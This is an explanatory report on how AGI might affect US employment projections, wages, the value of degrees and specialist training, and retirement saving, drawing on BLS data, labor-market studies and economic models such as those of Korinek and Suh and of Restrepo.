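Suppose an insurance industry employs 100,000 people, including 10,000 claims adjusters. Over ten years its output grows 20 percent and output per hour grows 10 percent, so it needs 100,000 × 1.2/1.1, or about 109,000 people. If the adjusters' share falls from 10 to 9 percent, the industry employs about 9,800 of them. If AGI instead made output per hour five times as high, the industry would need only 24,000 people in total to produce the same 20 percent increase in output.

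BLS rules out that second case by assumption. Technology affects output per hour, the industry trends and the occupational shares, and BLS expects all three to change at roughly their past pace. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* acknowledges that AI might speed up progress, but the agency departs from past trends only where it finds convincing evidence. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, the BLS economists Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) write that the methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change".

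The total is even less informative about AGI than the figures for single occupations. BLS assumes full employment in the final year, so nearly everyone who wants a job has one, whatever happens to technology. The 3.5 percent figure therefore mostly reflects the projected size of the workforce. In *Fewer Immigrants Means Fewer Workers, Less Growth*, the economist Dean Baker linked the similarly slow growth in the previous year's projections to lower immigration, since immigrants had accounted for 6.6 million of the 19.2 million jobs added from 2014 to 2024. AGI could affect the total if it led people to stop looking for work, as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect under rapid progress. But BLS also projects the share of people working or looking for work by extending past trends.

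BLS calls its figures projections rather than forecasts because they describe what would happen if its assumptions held. A student who uses them to choose a degree is treating them as forecasts of what will happen.

### What BLS expects by 2035

Private health care and social assistance adds 2.2 million jobs in the projections, or 37 percent of all new ones, mainly because the population is aging. Utilities grow fastest, at 9.8 percent, but add only 58,800 jobs because the sector is so small. Professional, scientific and technical services grow 8.6 percent and add 926,700 jobs.

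In the BLS projections, AI contributes to both job growth and job losses. BLS expects data centers to increase demand for electricity, and businesses to want more AI systems and advice on using them. It projects that computer and mathematical occupations will grow 7.3 percent, about twice the average, while office and administrative jobs will shrink by 4 percent, a loss of 752,100, as firms automate more of the work. Like J.P. Morgan's return forecast, these projections describe a future in which AI succeeds but AGI does not arrive.

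### The new AI exposure categories

Alongside the projections, BLS sorted 831 occupations into four levels of AI exposure, from low to very high. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the agency combined five existing measures. Three estimate how well AI's abilities match the work, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. BLS ranked the occupations on each measure, took the median rank within each of these two kinds of measure, and grouped occupations with similar results.

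BLS staff use AI exposure scores to decide which occupations to research, but a high score doesn't automatically lower the projected number of jobs. TechInformed notes that customer service representatives and web developers are both among the 206 occupations with very high exposure. BLS expects employment to fall 5 percent for the representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for the developers.

The categories have two serious limits for someone worried about AGI. The three theoretical measures cover only what AI could do by mid-2023. All five rankings are also relative, so an occupation in the middle would stay there even if AI became able to do every job twice as well. BLS warns that low exposure doesn't mean an occupation is safe.

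### How accurate earlier projections were

The latest check of BLS's ten-year projections covers 2014 to 2024. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* found that total employment, excluding farm workers and the self-employed, was 158.6 million in 2024. BLS had projected 149.1 million.

| Sector | Projected jobs in 2024 | Actual jobs in 2024 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 149.1 million | 158.6 million | 6.0% |
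| Health care and social assistance | 21.9 million | 22.5 million | 3.0% |
| Retail trade | 16.1 million | 15.5 million | 3.8% |
| Manufacturing | 11.4 million | 12.8 million | 11.3% |
| Utilities | 505,000 | 591,000 | 14.6% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 4.8 million | 6.7 million | 28.2% |
| Mining | 924,000 | 586,000 | 57.7% |

BLS was right 69 percent of the time about whether major sectors would grow or shrink. It expected utilities to shrink, but they grew, and it now expects them to grow faster than any other sector.

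BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports a better result for occupations, with the right direction for 86 percent of groups. Guessing growth for every group would have done almost as well, at about 82 percent, because 18 of the 22 major groups grew. BLS also compared its projections with a naive model in which each occupation keeps its share of total employment. BLS's projections were closer for 475 detailed occupations, and the naive model's were closer for 345.

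Average growth across occupations was 12.9 percent, about twice the projected 6.5 percent. BLS attributes the gap to the recoveries from the 2008 recession and the pandemic. In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market*, Heppner (2025) found that BLS often gets the direction of changes in the job mix right but has historically understated their total size by a factor of two to three. For example, BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow 23 percent, but it grew 553 percent.

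Machovec and colleagues describe two earlier BLS decisions about how to account for new technology. In the early 2000s, BLS saw that digital cameras would hurt photo-processing workers and projected that their employment would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. That projection was too cautious, as employment fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, BLS made no allowance for self-driving trucks. Caution was right in this case because the technology was late, and the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

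### What happened to the jobs that computers were supposed to take

The best-known automation forecast erred in the other direction. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations and put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk, meaning a probability of at least 70 percent. A 2022 BLS article, which gives the period for this claim as 2010 to 2030, examined occupations that writers on automation had called vulnerable and found little sign that they were losing jobs faster than before.

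*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the risk scores of 70 occupations with changes in their employment and pay from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones. The scores were therefore somewhat informative, but far fewer than half of all jobs disappeared. Pay rose by more than 20 percent in all three groups, before adjusting for inflation.

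The averages are easily skewed because a tiny occupation counts as much as a large one. Employment of fashion and other models rose 131 percent, and without them employment in the high-risk occupations would have fallen by about 6 percent on average. The 70 occupations are also an unusual sample, chosen because Copilot's abilities matched their work either very well or very badly.

### Evidence on AI and jobs to late 2026

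The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

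The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it is widening. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and pay has not adjusted. Employment fell where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or rose where they use it to help with their own work. Experienced workers show no similar gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. However, the gap persists when they exclude technology firms or account for higher interest rates, which many people blame for weak hiring.

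Government figures also show weakness in some exposed jobs. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations BLS had identified as exposed fell 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. Customer service lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald. BLS projects that the occupation will lose 141,800 jobs over the ten years to 2035. The two figures come from different data series, but one more year of losses that size would equal most of the projected ten-year decline.

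In France, firms have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts since late 2022, and the drop has been larger in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found that fewer contracts were ending too. Firms that use AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

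Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they compared workers who had started using chatbots with those who had not, and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Their results rule out average changes of more than a percent or two.

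Layoffs that companies attribute to AI remain a small part of the total. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That averages about 5,000 a month. Announced US job cuts for any reason averaged about 75,000 a month in early 2026, according to a separate count cited by Broady and colleagues. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut staff to pay for data centers. Layoff counts also exclude people whom companies decided not to hire. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though HRD America reported that payrolls had shrunk by 6,000.

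### Why the findings differ

Some of these results are compatible because they measure different things. If a firm hires ten fewer graduates and ten fewer employees leave, hiring falls but employment stays the same. The French study found roughly this pattern. The Danish study followed people who already had jobs, so it would mostly miss graduates who never got one.

Comparing employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs can overstate job losses. Suppose each group has 1,000 young workers, and 50 move from exposed jobs to other jobs. Employment in exposed jobs is then 950/1,050 of employment in other jobs, a gap of almost 10 percent, although nobody is out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 19 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can understate losses, because firms that use AI may take customers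 from the others, and the job losses may then appear at the firms without AI.

The studies also cover different periods, places and samples. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI could do much less than it could in mid-2026. US firms can dismiss people more easily than French firms can. The US payroll sample contains few very small firms and no firm that opened or closed during the study.

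The Canadian and US results are harder to reconcile. In the US payroll data, young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs, while in Canada hiring of young people fell in those jobs too. Even within the United States, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one study that links AI exposure to rising employment in a sector and another that finds less hiring of early-career workers. The most reasonable reading is that AI has not yet noticeably reduced total employment but has probably made it harder, by an uncertain amount, for some young people to get a first job.

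### How students and young researchers have responded

Students seem to be more pessimistic about computing jobs than BLS, which projects twice the average job growth in the field. US undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard. Over two years, enrollment in the field fell 18 percent in undergraduate programs and 27 percent in graduate programs, while undergraduate enrollment as a whole rose slightly.

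The enrollment figures reflect students' expectations, which can be wrong. Computer science enrollment also fell after the internet crash of 2000, years before a long boom in software hiring. AI may not be the only cause of the current decline, since graduate programs depend heavily on foreign students and therefore on visa policy.

Young mathematicians have seen AI overtake them in parts of their work. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The survey measured intentions rather than departures, and worried people may have been more likely to respond.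 Still, Frey and Osborne had estimated a less than 5 percent chance that mathematicians' jobs would be automated, so choosing the career for its low score in an exposure table would have given little protection.

### What weaker systems can show about AGI

Employment in an occupation can grow while AI takes over most of its tasks, then collapse when AI takes over the rest. Suppose 100 translators each finish 10 documents a day. AI begins doing half the work, so each translator finishes 20 and the price halves. If customers then want 2,500 documents a day instead of 1,000, the industry needs 125 translators. Once AI can do the whole job at lower cost, the industry may need almost none. An economist who studied the first stage would correctly find that AI had created jobs, but would learn very little about employment in the second stage.

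Most of the studies that find small effects describe the first stage. They are good evidence about how quickly firms adopt AI and whether firms respond by hiring less or by dismissing people, both of which would still matter after AGI. Even the decline among young workers is weak evidence about the second stage, because it may come from AI that can replace a beginner but not an experienced colleague.

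Experienced workers are therefore the group to watch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI has acquired textbook knowledge sooner than the knowledge people gain on the job. AGI would by definition have both, so a gap like the one among 22- to 25-year-olds should eventually appear among people in their forties. The data showed no such gap by June 2026, but they end before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

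Payroll records could show such a change within months. BLS will revise its projections every year, but it was still updating its evaluation of the 2014 to 2024 projections in April 2026. On that timetable, a student who starts college in 2027 will learn in about 2037 how accurate the current projections were.

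## Wages and the value of training after AGI

A student choosing a degree in 2027 needs to know what a job will pay as well as whether it will exist. Automation can raise pay and employment for years before it lowers them. *How not to lose your job to AI* (Benjamin Todd, 80,000 Hours, June 2025) gives the example of cash machines, which helped reduce the number of tellers per bank branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment grew for about two decades, peaking in 2008. It then fell, probably because of online banking.

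### The task model

Economists explain this pattern with a task model, which treats work as a collection of tasks, some of which machines can do. When machines take over a task, the people who did it compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers pay. But the machines' output is now plentiful, so the remaining tasks limit production and each worker who does them adds more value, which raises pay.

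Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out which effect is larger. Suppose a machine is exactly as good as a person at any task it can do. Let *f* be the share of tasks that only people can do and *K* the number of machines per worker. If tasks are moderately hard to substitute (*σ* = 1/2, in the notation of the growth models), their formula for the wage becomes

wage = ( *f* / ((1 − *f*)²/*K* + *f*²) )²,

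where 1 is the wage with no automation. The formula applies while machines are plentiful relative to the tasks they can do. Once they are not, people work alongside machines on the same tasks, and the wage equals what a machine earns, which is also 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage, 10 machines per worker | Labor share, 10 machines per worker | Wage, 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
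| 50% | 3.3 | 91% | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 65% | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 38% | 18.6 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 11% | 30.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 9% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 9% | 1.0 |

With ten machines per worker, pay more than quadruples by the time machines can do 70 percent of tasks, then falls by about three-quarters as that share rises to 90 percent. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, pay falls later and more steeply. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, workers see only rising wages until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, and then wages drop by 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent.

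More machines postpone the fall in wages, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. But no number of machines prevents the fall once machines can do every task. Todd reports a similar result from Epoch AI's GATE model, in which wages rise about tenfold until 2037 and then crash. If people remain necessary for 1 percent of tasks, wages in that model keep rising indefinitely. The table shows that wage gains also require enough machines. With 1 percent of tasks left to people, 100 machines per worker would not raise wages, while 1,000 would raise them to about 86 times the starting level.

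### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform all tasks people can, which is stricter than the definition used here because it includes physical work. They rank tasks by how much computing they require and assume that machines can do harder tasks each year. Their two AGI dates are based on Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Assumption | What happens to wages |
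|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks 1% a year and never reaches zero | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly master many tasks, but some hard ones always remain | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 as capital catches up |

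Wages after AGI depend on whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. If there is, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. If there is no limit, wages can rise forever, as long as automation doesn't outpace saving.

In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse during a boom, with economic growth eventually reaching 18 percent a year. Korinek and Suh assume that, at the start, machines already do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive 66 percent of income. Those values imply that wages after the collapse are about 64 percent below their starting level.

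Wages could start growing again if AI also speeds up research, because people and machines would both become more productive. Scarce land or minerals would hold wages down. If their owners receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't model them together, so their models don't show whether wages would rise or fall in the long run.

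The version with different kinds of workers is more directly relevant to education. In it, a worker's human capital loses all its value when machines can do the hardest task that worker can do, and workers with the most human capital lose the most.

### Restrepo on work after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also assumes that AI can do all valuable work, including physical and social work, but allows that some of it may need a great deal of computing. This report defines AGI as costing no more than a person, so Restrepo's version could arrive earlier and replace fewer people. A published response, *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), praises Restrepo's economic definition of AGI.

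In Restrepo's analysis, the cost of computing sets the wage. Suppose the computing that replaces an hour of an accountant's work could produce $30 of output elsewhere. No employer would pay an accountant more than $30 an hour, because AI would be cheaper. If accountants asked for much less, employers would hire them and use the computing for something else, which would push pay back up toward $30.

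Restrepo uses "bottleneck" for work that growth can't do without, such as producing energy or moving goods, even if machines can do it. AI eventually does all of this work, sometimes alongside people. Other work, such as hospitality, crafts or customer support, is "supplementary", and people may keep some of it because automating it isn't worth the computing. Restrepo only raises the possibility that much of today's work will never be automated, so Fortune (2026) overstates the argument by presenting it as a case that most human work won't be. Even then, people would keep these jobs only if they earned less than the computing would cost.

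As computing grows and the number of workers doesn't, labor's share of income falls toward zero, though that limit could be far off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If computing keeps doubling every ten months, computers will take roughly 14 to 19 years to match that capacity, and workers could still receive up to half of income at that point. A plan that ends in 2040 should allow for a fall in labor's share, but not to zero.

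Wages also depend on how automation proceeds. If computing is scarce, employers automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on better software, each breakthrough can automate a task at once, and pay for a skill drops abruptly when AI learns the last task that requires it. Someone halfway through a long training program would have little warning of the drop.

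### Why one analysis is more optimistic about pay

In both Restrepo's analysis and Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, people end up earning what it would cost to have a machine do the same work, output grows with the number of machines, and nearly all income goes to the machines' owners. But Restrepo concludes that total wages will be at least as high as before AGI, while wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

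Restrepo argues that workers would never accept less in total than before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without it and produce what they did before. This holds if they need only their own skills. The table illustrates the argument, since the wage is 1.0 with either no automation or complete automation. Korinek and Suh start their scenarios partway down the table, where machines have already raised pay, so pay can fall from there.

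Today's workers also depend on buildings, equipment and land that other people own. In a zone without AGI, they would have to rent these at prices that AGI companies could afford. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument weakens when such resources are scarce. Wages and the returns on these resources would still rise in total, but this helps people who own the resources more than those who rent them. Korinek and Suh's starting point is therefore closer to the present economy. Restrepo's guarantee also covers workers as a group rather than any one profession.

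### The labor share today

Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, a share that has fallen since about 1970. Korinek and colleagues put today's labor share at 60 percent in their scenarios to 2030. The two figures aren't comparable, partly because the first leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work.

In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls to 45 percent by 2030, while the economy is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Workers would then receive 0.45 × 1.32 = 0.59, or 59 percent of what the economy would have produced without AI, compared with the 60 percent they would have received in that case. Total pay can therefore remain nearly unchanged even when the labor share falls. The scenario still matters for someone choosing a career, because pay shifts sharply between occupations.

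### Whether human work could keep its value

Comparative advantage is the oldest reason to think people would still have paid work after AGI. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still employs one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. Computing power is also scarce, so AGI would leave some work to people. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison between AGI trading with people and people trading with ants.

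Restrepo agrees that human work would keep some value but doubts that people and AI would divide essential work permanently, because AI's part would keep expanding while the human part stayed fixed, and growth would stall until AI took over the human part too. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If the computing that replaces an hour of bookkeeping costs $2, a bookkeeper can earn at most $2 an hour, and that limit falls as AGI gets cheaper.

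Customers' preference for human service is a more durable source of wages. In a May interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd cited the economist Alex Imas's view that "relational" jobs such as caregiving and luxury services could expand greatly. If output triples and customers spend 20 percent of it on work they want done by a person, workers earn as much in total as they do now from a 60 percent share of output. Cheap robots wouldn't change that, because customers would be paying for the person.

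People often give up a preference for human workers when the alternative is good and cheap. Todd notes that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding but play a recording instead. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Displaced workers would also compete for the jobs where customers still prefer humans, so pay could fall even as demand grew.

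Laws can reserve work for people regardless of price, and professional associations will lobby for such laws. However, if a law requires a lawyer to approve each contract, and AGI lets each lawyer approve 100 a day instead of 5, the same number of contracts needs one-twentieth as many lawyers. Korinek and Suh also expect human judges to become hard to defend once machines are clearly fairer. When they model a government that slows automation to maximize wages, wages keep growing, but society eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

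Over the next decade, the case for training is strongest in physical work. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay in jobs such as construction and electrical work is 34 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, while pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 percent lower. The model leaves out advances in robotics, and it assumes that a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage.

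Todd thinks it would take about a billion robots to automate all manual jobs, compared with present production in the millions. If factories made 5 million suitable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, their total output would pass a billion in the eighth year. If AGI arrived in 2033 and automated office work, and cheap robots did the same to the trades eight years later, an electrician who started work at 20 in 2027 would still have about 30 years left to work.

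Many economists expect human skills to remain useful. Karger and colleagues found that 72 percent of the economists they surveyed support retraining for workers affected by AI, while 37 percent support a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense only if those workers can move into jobs that still pay.

### What a degree is worth

Suppose a student takes a degree from 2027 to 2030. Fees and lost pay have a present cost of $150,000, the degree adds $30,000 a year to pay from 2031, and the discount rate is 3 percent. If the premium lasts *n* years, the degree's net value today is

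$30,000 × (1 − 1.03^−*n*) / (0.03 × 1.03⁴) − $150,000.

The degree is worth about $466,000 if its wage premium lasts 40 years. If AGI ends the premium after 2040, the degree is worth about $77,000, and if AGI ends it after 2035, the student loses about $28,000.

These outcomes still have to be weighted by probability. A 40 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2040, spread evenly as a constant yearly chance, means a 28 percent chance by the end of 2035 and a further 12 percent in the next five years. If the premium otherwise lasts 40 years, the average is

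0.28 × (−$28,000) + 0.12 × $77,000 + 0.60 × $466,000 = about $281,000.

This estimate is too optimistic, because AGI could also arrive between 2041 and 2070. If the yearly chance of AGI stays the same after 2040, the average net gain from the degree is about $163,000. The average is positive because the gain from a full career is much larger than the loss from a career cut short by AGI. The degree stops being worthwhile only when the chance of AGI by 2040 reaches about 70 percent.

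The premium can also disappear without a collapse in graduates' pay. Suppose a graduate in an office job would earn $90,000 and a manual worker without a degree $60,000. With the pay changes in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the graduate would earn about $79,700 and the manual worker about $80,400. Higher interest rates would also reduce the present value of the 40-year premium, which falls from $466,000 to about $208,000 at a discount rate of 6 percent.

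### Long training, short training and starting work

The next table compares the degree with two hypothetical alternatives. One is ten years of specialist training, roughly like medicine, with a present cost of $350,000 and a gain of $100,000 a year from 2037. The other is a one-year course that costs $20,000 and adds $5,000 a year from 2028. Values are in thousands of dollars relative to starting work at once, and the last two columns assume that the same yearly chance of AGI continues to 2070.

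| Path | Premium lasts to 2070 | Ends after 2040 | Ends after 2035 | Average, 40% chance of AGI by 2040 | Average, 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist training | +1,222 | −73 | −350 | +327 | +23 |
| Degree | +466 | +77 | −28 | +163 | +51 |
| One-year course | +96 | +32 | +14 | +45 | +25 |

If the chance of AGI by 2040 is 40 percent, specialist training still has the highest average return, but it is also the only option that could lose someone hundreds of thousands of dollars. At 60 percent, the degree has the highest average return. At 80 percent, specialist training loses an average of $200,000 and the degree loses $42,000, while the short course gains $8,000. Someone who would have to borrow the $350,000 should be more cautious than these averages suggest.

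The table is unfair to long training in that it assumes the student pays for all ten years even if AGI arrives in the sixth. A student who can leave early, or who earns a salary while training, risks less. But it also leaves out a benefit of starting work early. If wages rise steeply before they fall, as in the GATE model, someone in training until 2036 would miss most of the best-paid years.

### Career advice based on AI timelines

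Jad Tarifi, a former Google executive, gives the most drastic advice. He thinks law and medical degrees take so long that AI will catch up before students graduate (Fore, 2025, *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste of time*). He also advises against PhDs. As the founder of an AI company, he has a reason to expect fast progress, and he treats one possible arrival date as certain.

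Futurism objects that a shortage of doctors is already looming, so patients will suffer if students follow Tarifi's advice and AI stalls. An individual student also has a financial reason to study medicine, because doctors will be scarce and well paid if many others avoid the field and AGI comes late.

Todd's 2025 advice is more moderate. He suggests caution about PhDs and medicine but accepts one or two years of training. He thinks most students should finish college, and he usually advises against dropping out without an offer of paid work. He recommends skills that are hard for AI, that help people put AI to use, that produce things people want more of, and that take others a long time to learn. His examples include management and skilled physical work.

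Advice about particular skills goes out of date quickly. Todd based part of his list on AI being able to do software tasks about one hour long, but within nine months METR's estimate for the best model was about 12 hours. In *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, 80,000 Hours recalls telling many people to learn to code about ten years earlier. The advice worked out well for those who followed it, but the organization now considers whether to learn to code a much more ambiguous question.

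By May 2026 Todd was planning for three timelines, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and thought that not everyone should bet on the shortest. He also argued against telling a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber. Suppose consultants earn $100,000 and plumbers $65,000. If consultants' pay falls 2 percent a year and plumbers' rises 3 percent, plumbers will take almost nine years to catch up. They would catch up much sooner if consultants' pay dropped abruptly, as in Restrepo's software-driven path. For a student already undecided between college and a trade, Todd thinks AI strengthens the case for the trade.

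An older objection is that AI timelines should matter less than personal fit. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) addresses people who want to do good with their careers, and uses a forecast with a median of July 2027. Even then, a six-year delay would leave 45 percent of a career's expected value, so a PhD that more than doubled someone's later impact would be worth it. Lawsen adds that PhD students already do useful research. A commenter replied that early work on AI safety may be worth several times as much as later work, in which case the delay would lose more value. Lawsen's point about fit still applies to someone who just wants a good income, because a student who is likely to quit medicine shouldn't start it, whatever happens with AI.

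*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* proposes taking only steps that would be worthwhile even if nothing transformative happened for 15 years. It favors work whose results are hard to check, such as deciding which problem to solve, and warns against letting AI do the difficult thinking. Endoscopists who routinely used AI performed measurably worse when they worked without it.

The test protects people from giving up too much because they expect AGI, but not from the opposite mistake. Ten years of specialist training passes easily because it pays off well if nothing changes, but in the example it loses $350,000 if AGI ends the premium after 2035. A student considering such a program should also ask what they would have gained if they had to stop after three or four years.

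## Saving and planning when AGI is possible

AGI could cost workers their wages, which is a reason to save more, but it could also make everyone rich or kill everyone, and either possibility is a reason to save less. People who take AGI seriously therefore disagree about saving for retirement, and at least one of them stopped years ago.

### Four views on retirement saving

Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all people by 2030 and robots to eventually outnumber humans. He argues that output would then be so large that everyone could have whatever they wanted, with or without savings.

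Musk's reasons support the prediction of enormous output much better than the prediction that everyone will share it, because the robots' owners could keep what the robots produce. The timing also has to be right. If abundance arrives in 25 years rather than 15, a person who retires in 2041 without savings will be poor for a decade.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, has stopped saving, for the opposite reason. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares still has the employer retirement account he opened at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. He thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that humanity has less than a decade left.

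Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager defends ordinary saving in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). If AI is like railroads or electricity, markets will rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI is far more powerful and cures cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. If it disappoints, share prices could fall for years. Schrager concludes that people save because they can't know which future they will get. Olivia Mitchell, a Wharton professor, makes a similar point in the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026) and calls Musk's advice risky.

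Schrager's scenarios don't include one in which AGI replaces most workers and they get nothing in return. In her most optimistic scenario, people whose work AI can't do, such as caregivers, earn more. She mentions extinction but says it shouldn't dictate anyone's retirement strategy.

Other people would save *more* because they expect AGI to push wages toward zero, which would leave most people dependent on what they already own or what governments give them.

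### What a saved dollar is worth in four futures

These views differ mainly in which future they emphasize. We can combine them by multiplying the probability of each future by how much good an extra saved dollar would do there, then adding the results. That good depends on how much the dollar has grown and how badly its owner needs it. If aversion to uneven consumption is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who spends twice as much.

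Suppose a person expects $45,000 a year in retirement if AGI never comes, with $15,000 from savings and the rest from a public pension and part-time work. The probabilities and amounts in this example are invented.

| Future | Chance | $1 saved grows to | Yearly spending in retirement | Worth of the saved dollar (no AGI = 1) | Chance × worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 60% | $3 | $45,000 | 1 | 0.60 |
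| AGI with shared abundance | 20% | $6 | $600,000 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AGI with wages gone and capital decisive | 10% | $6 | $30,000 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Catastrophe | 10% | Nothing | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 0.93 |

Savings are nearly or completely useless in 30 percent of cases, but a saved dollar is still worth on average only 7 percent less than if AGI were impossible, because it does three times as much good if the saver's other income disappears. If the chance of losing other income were 20 percent and the chance of shared abundance only 10 percent, a saved dollar would be worth about 20 percent more than if AGI were impossible, which would be a reason to save more.

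The value of savings is hardest to estimate under shared abundance. If everyone receives food, housing and medical care, savings will buy only extras, though they will be worth more if those extras include expensive life-extending treatments. Assigning savings a value of zero in a catastrophe is right for human extinction, but they could still matter after a war or financial collapse that people survived.

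Schrager is right that nobody can prepare for extinction by saving. The probability of extinction still matters, because money saved for a retirement that never happens could have been spent earlier.

### Cutting savings in proportion to the risk

A simple rule would be to cut retirement saving in proportion to the chance of transformative AI before retirement. Someone who puts that chance at 40 percent would save 60 percent as much as usual. The rule assumes that savings will be useless after transformative AI because everyone will be either rich or dead.

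A model with two periods, working life and retirement, can test this. A person starts with some wealth, saves a fraction *s* of it and spends the rest before retiring. Savings matter with probability *p*. The person has no other retirement income, cares equally about both periods, and values money logarithmically, so that each doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction. They choose *s* to maximize

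ln(1 − *s*) + *p* × ln(*s*).

At the best savings rate, moving a little more money into retirement does as much expected good as it costs now, so 1/(1 − *s*) = *p*/*s*. This gives

*s* = *p*/(1 + *p*).

If savings are certain to matter, the person saves 50 percent of their wealth. If the chance is 60 percent, the best rate is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 percent. That is a cut of a quarter, whereas the rule would cut saving by 40 percent, to 30 percent of wealth. The rule goes too far because each cut leaves the person poorer in the futures where they do retire, which makes the remaining savings more valuable. (The return on savings drops out of the formula, because with logarithmic utility a higher return makes saving more rewarding and less necessary to the same degree.)

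The last two columns assume the person also expects a public pension with a present value of 20 percent of their wealth, which changes the best rate to (*p* − 0.2)/(1 + *p*).

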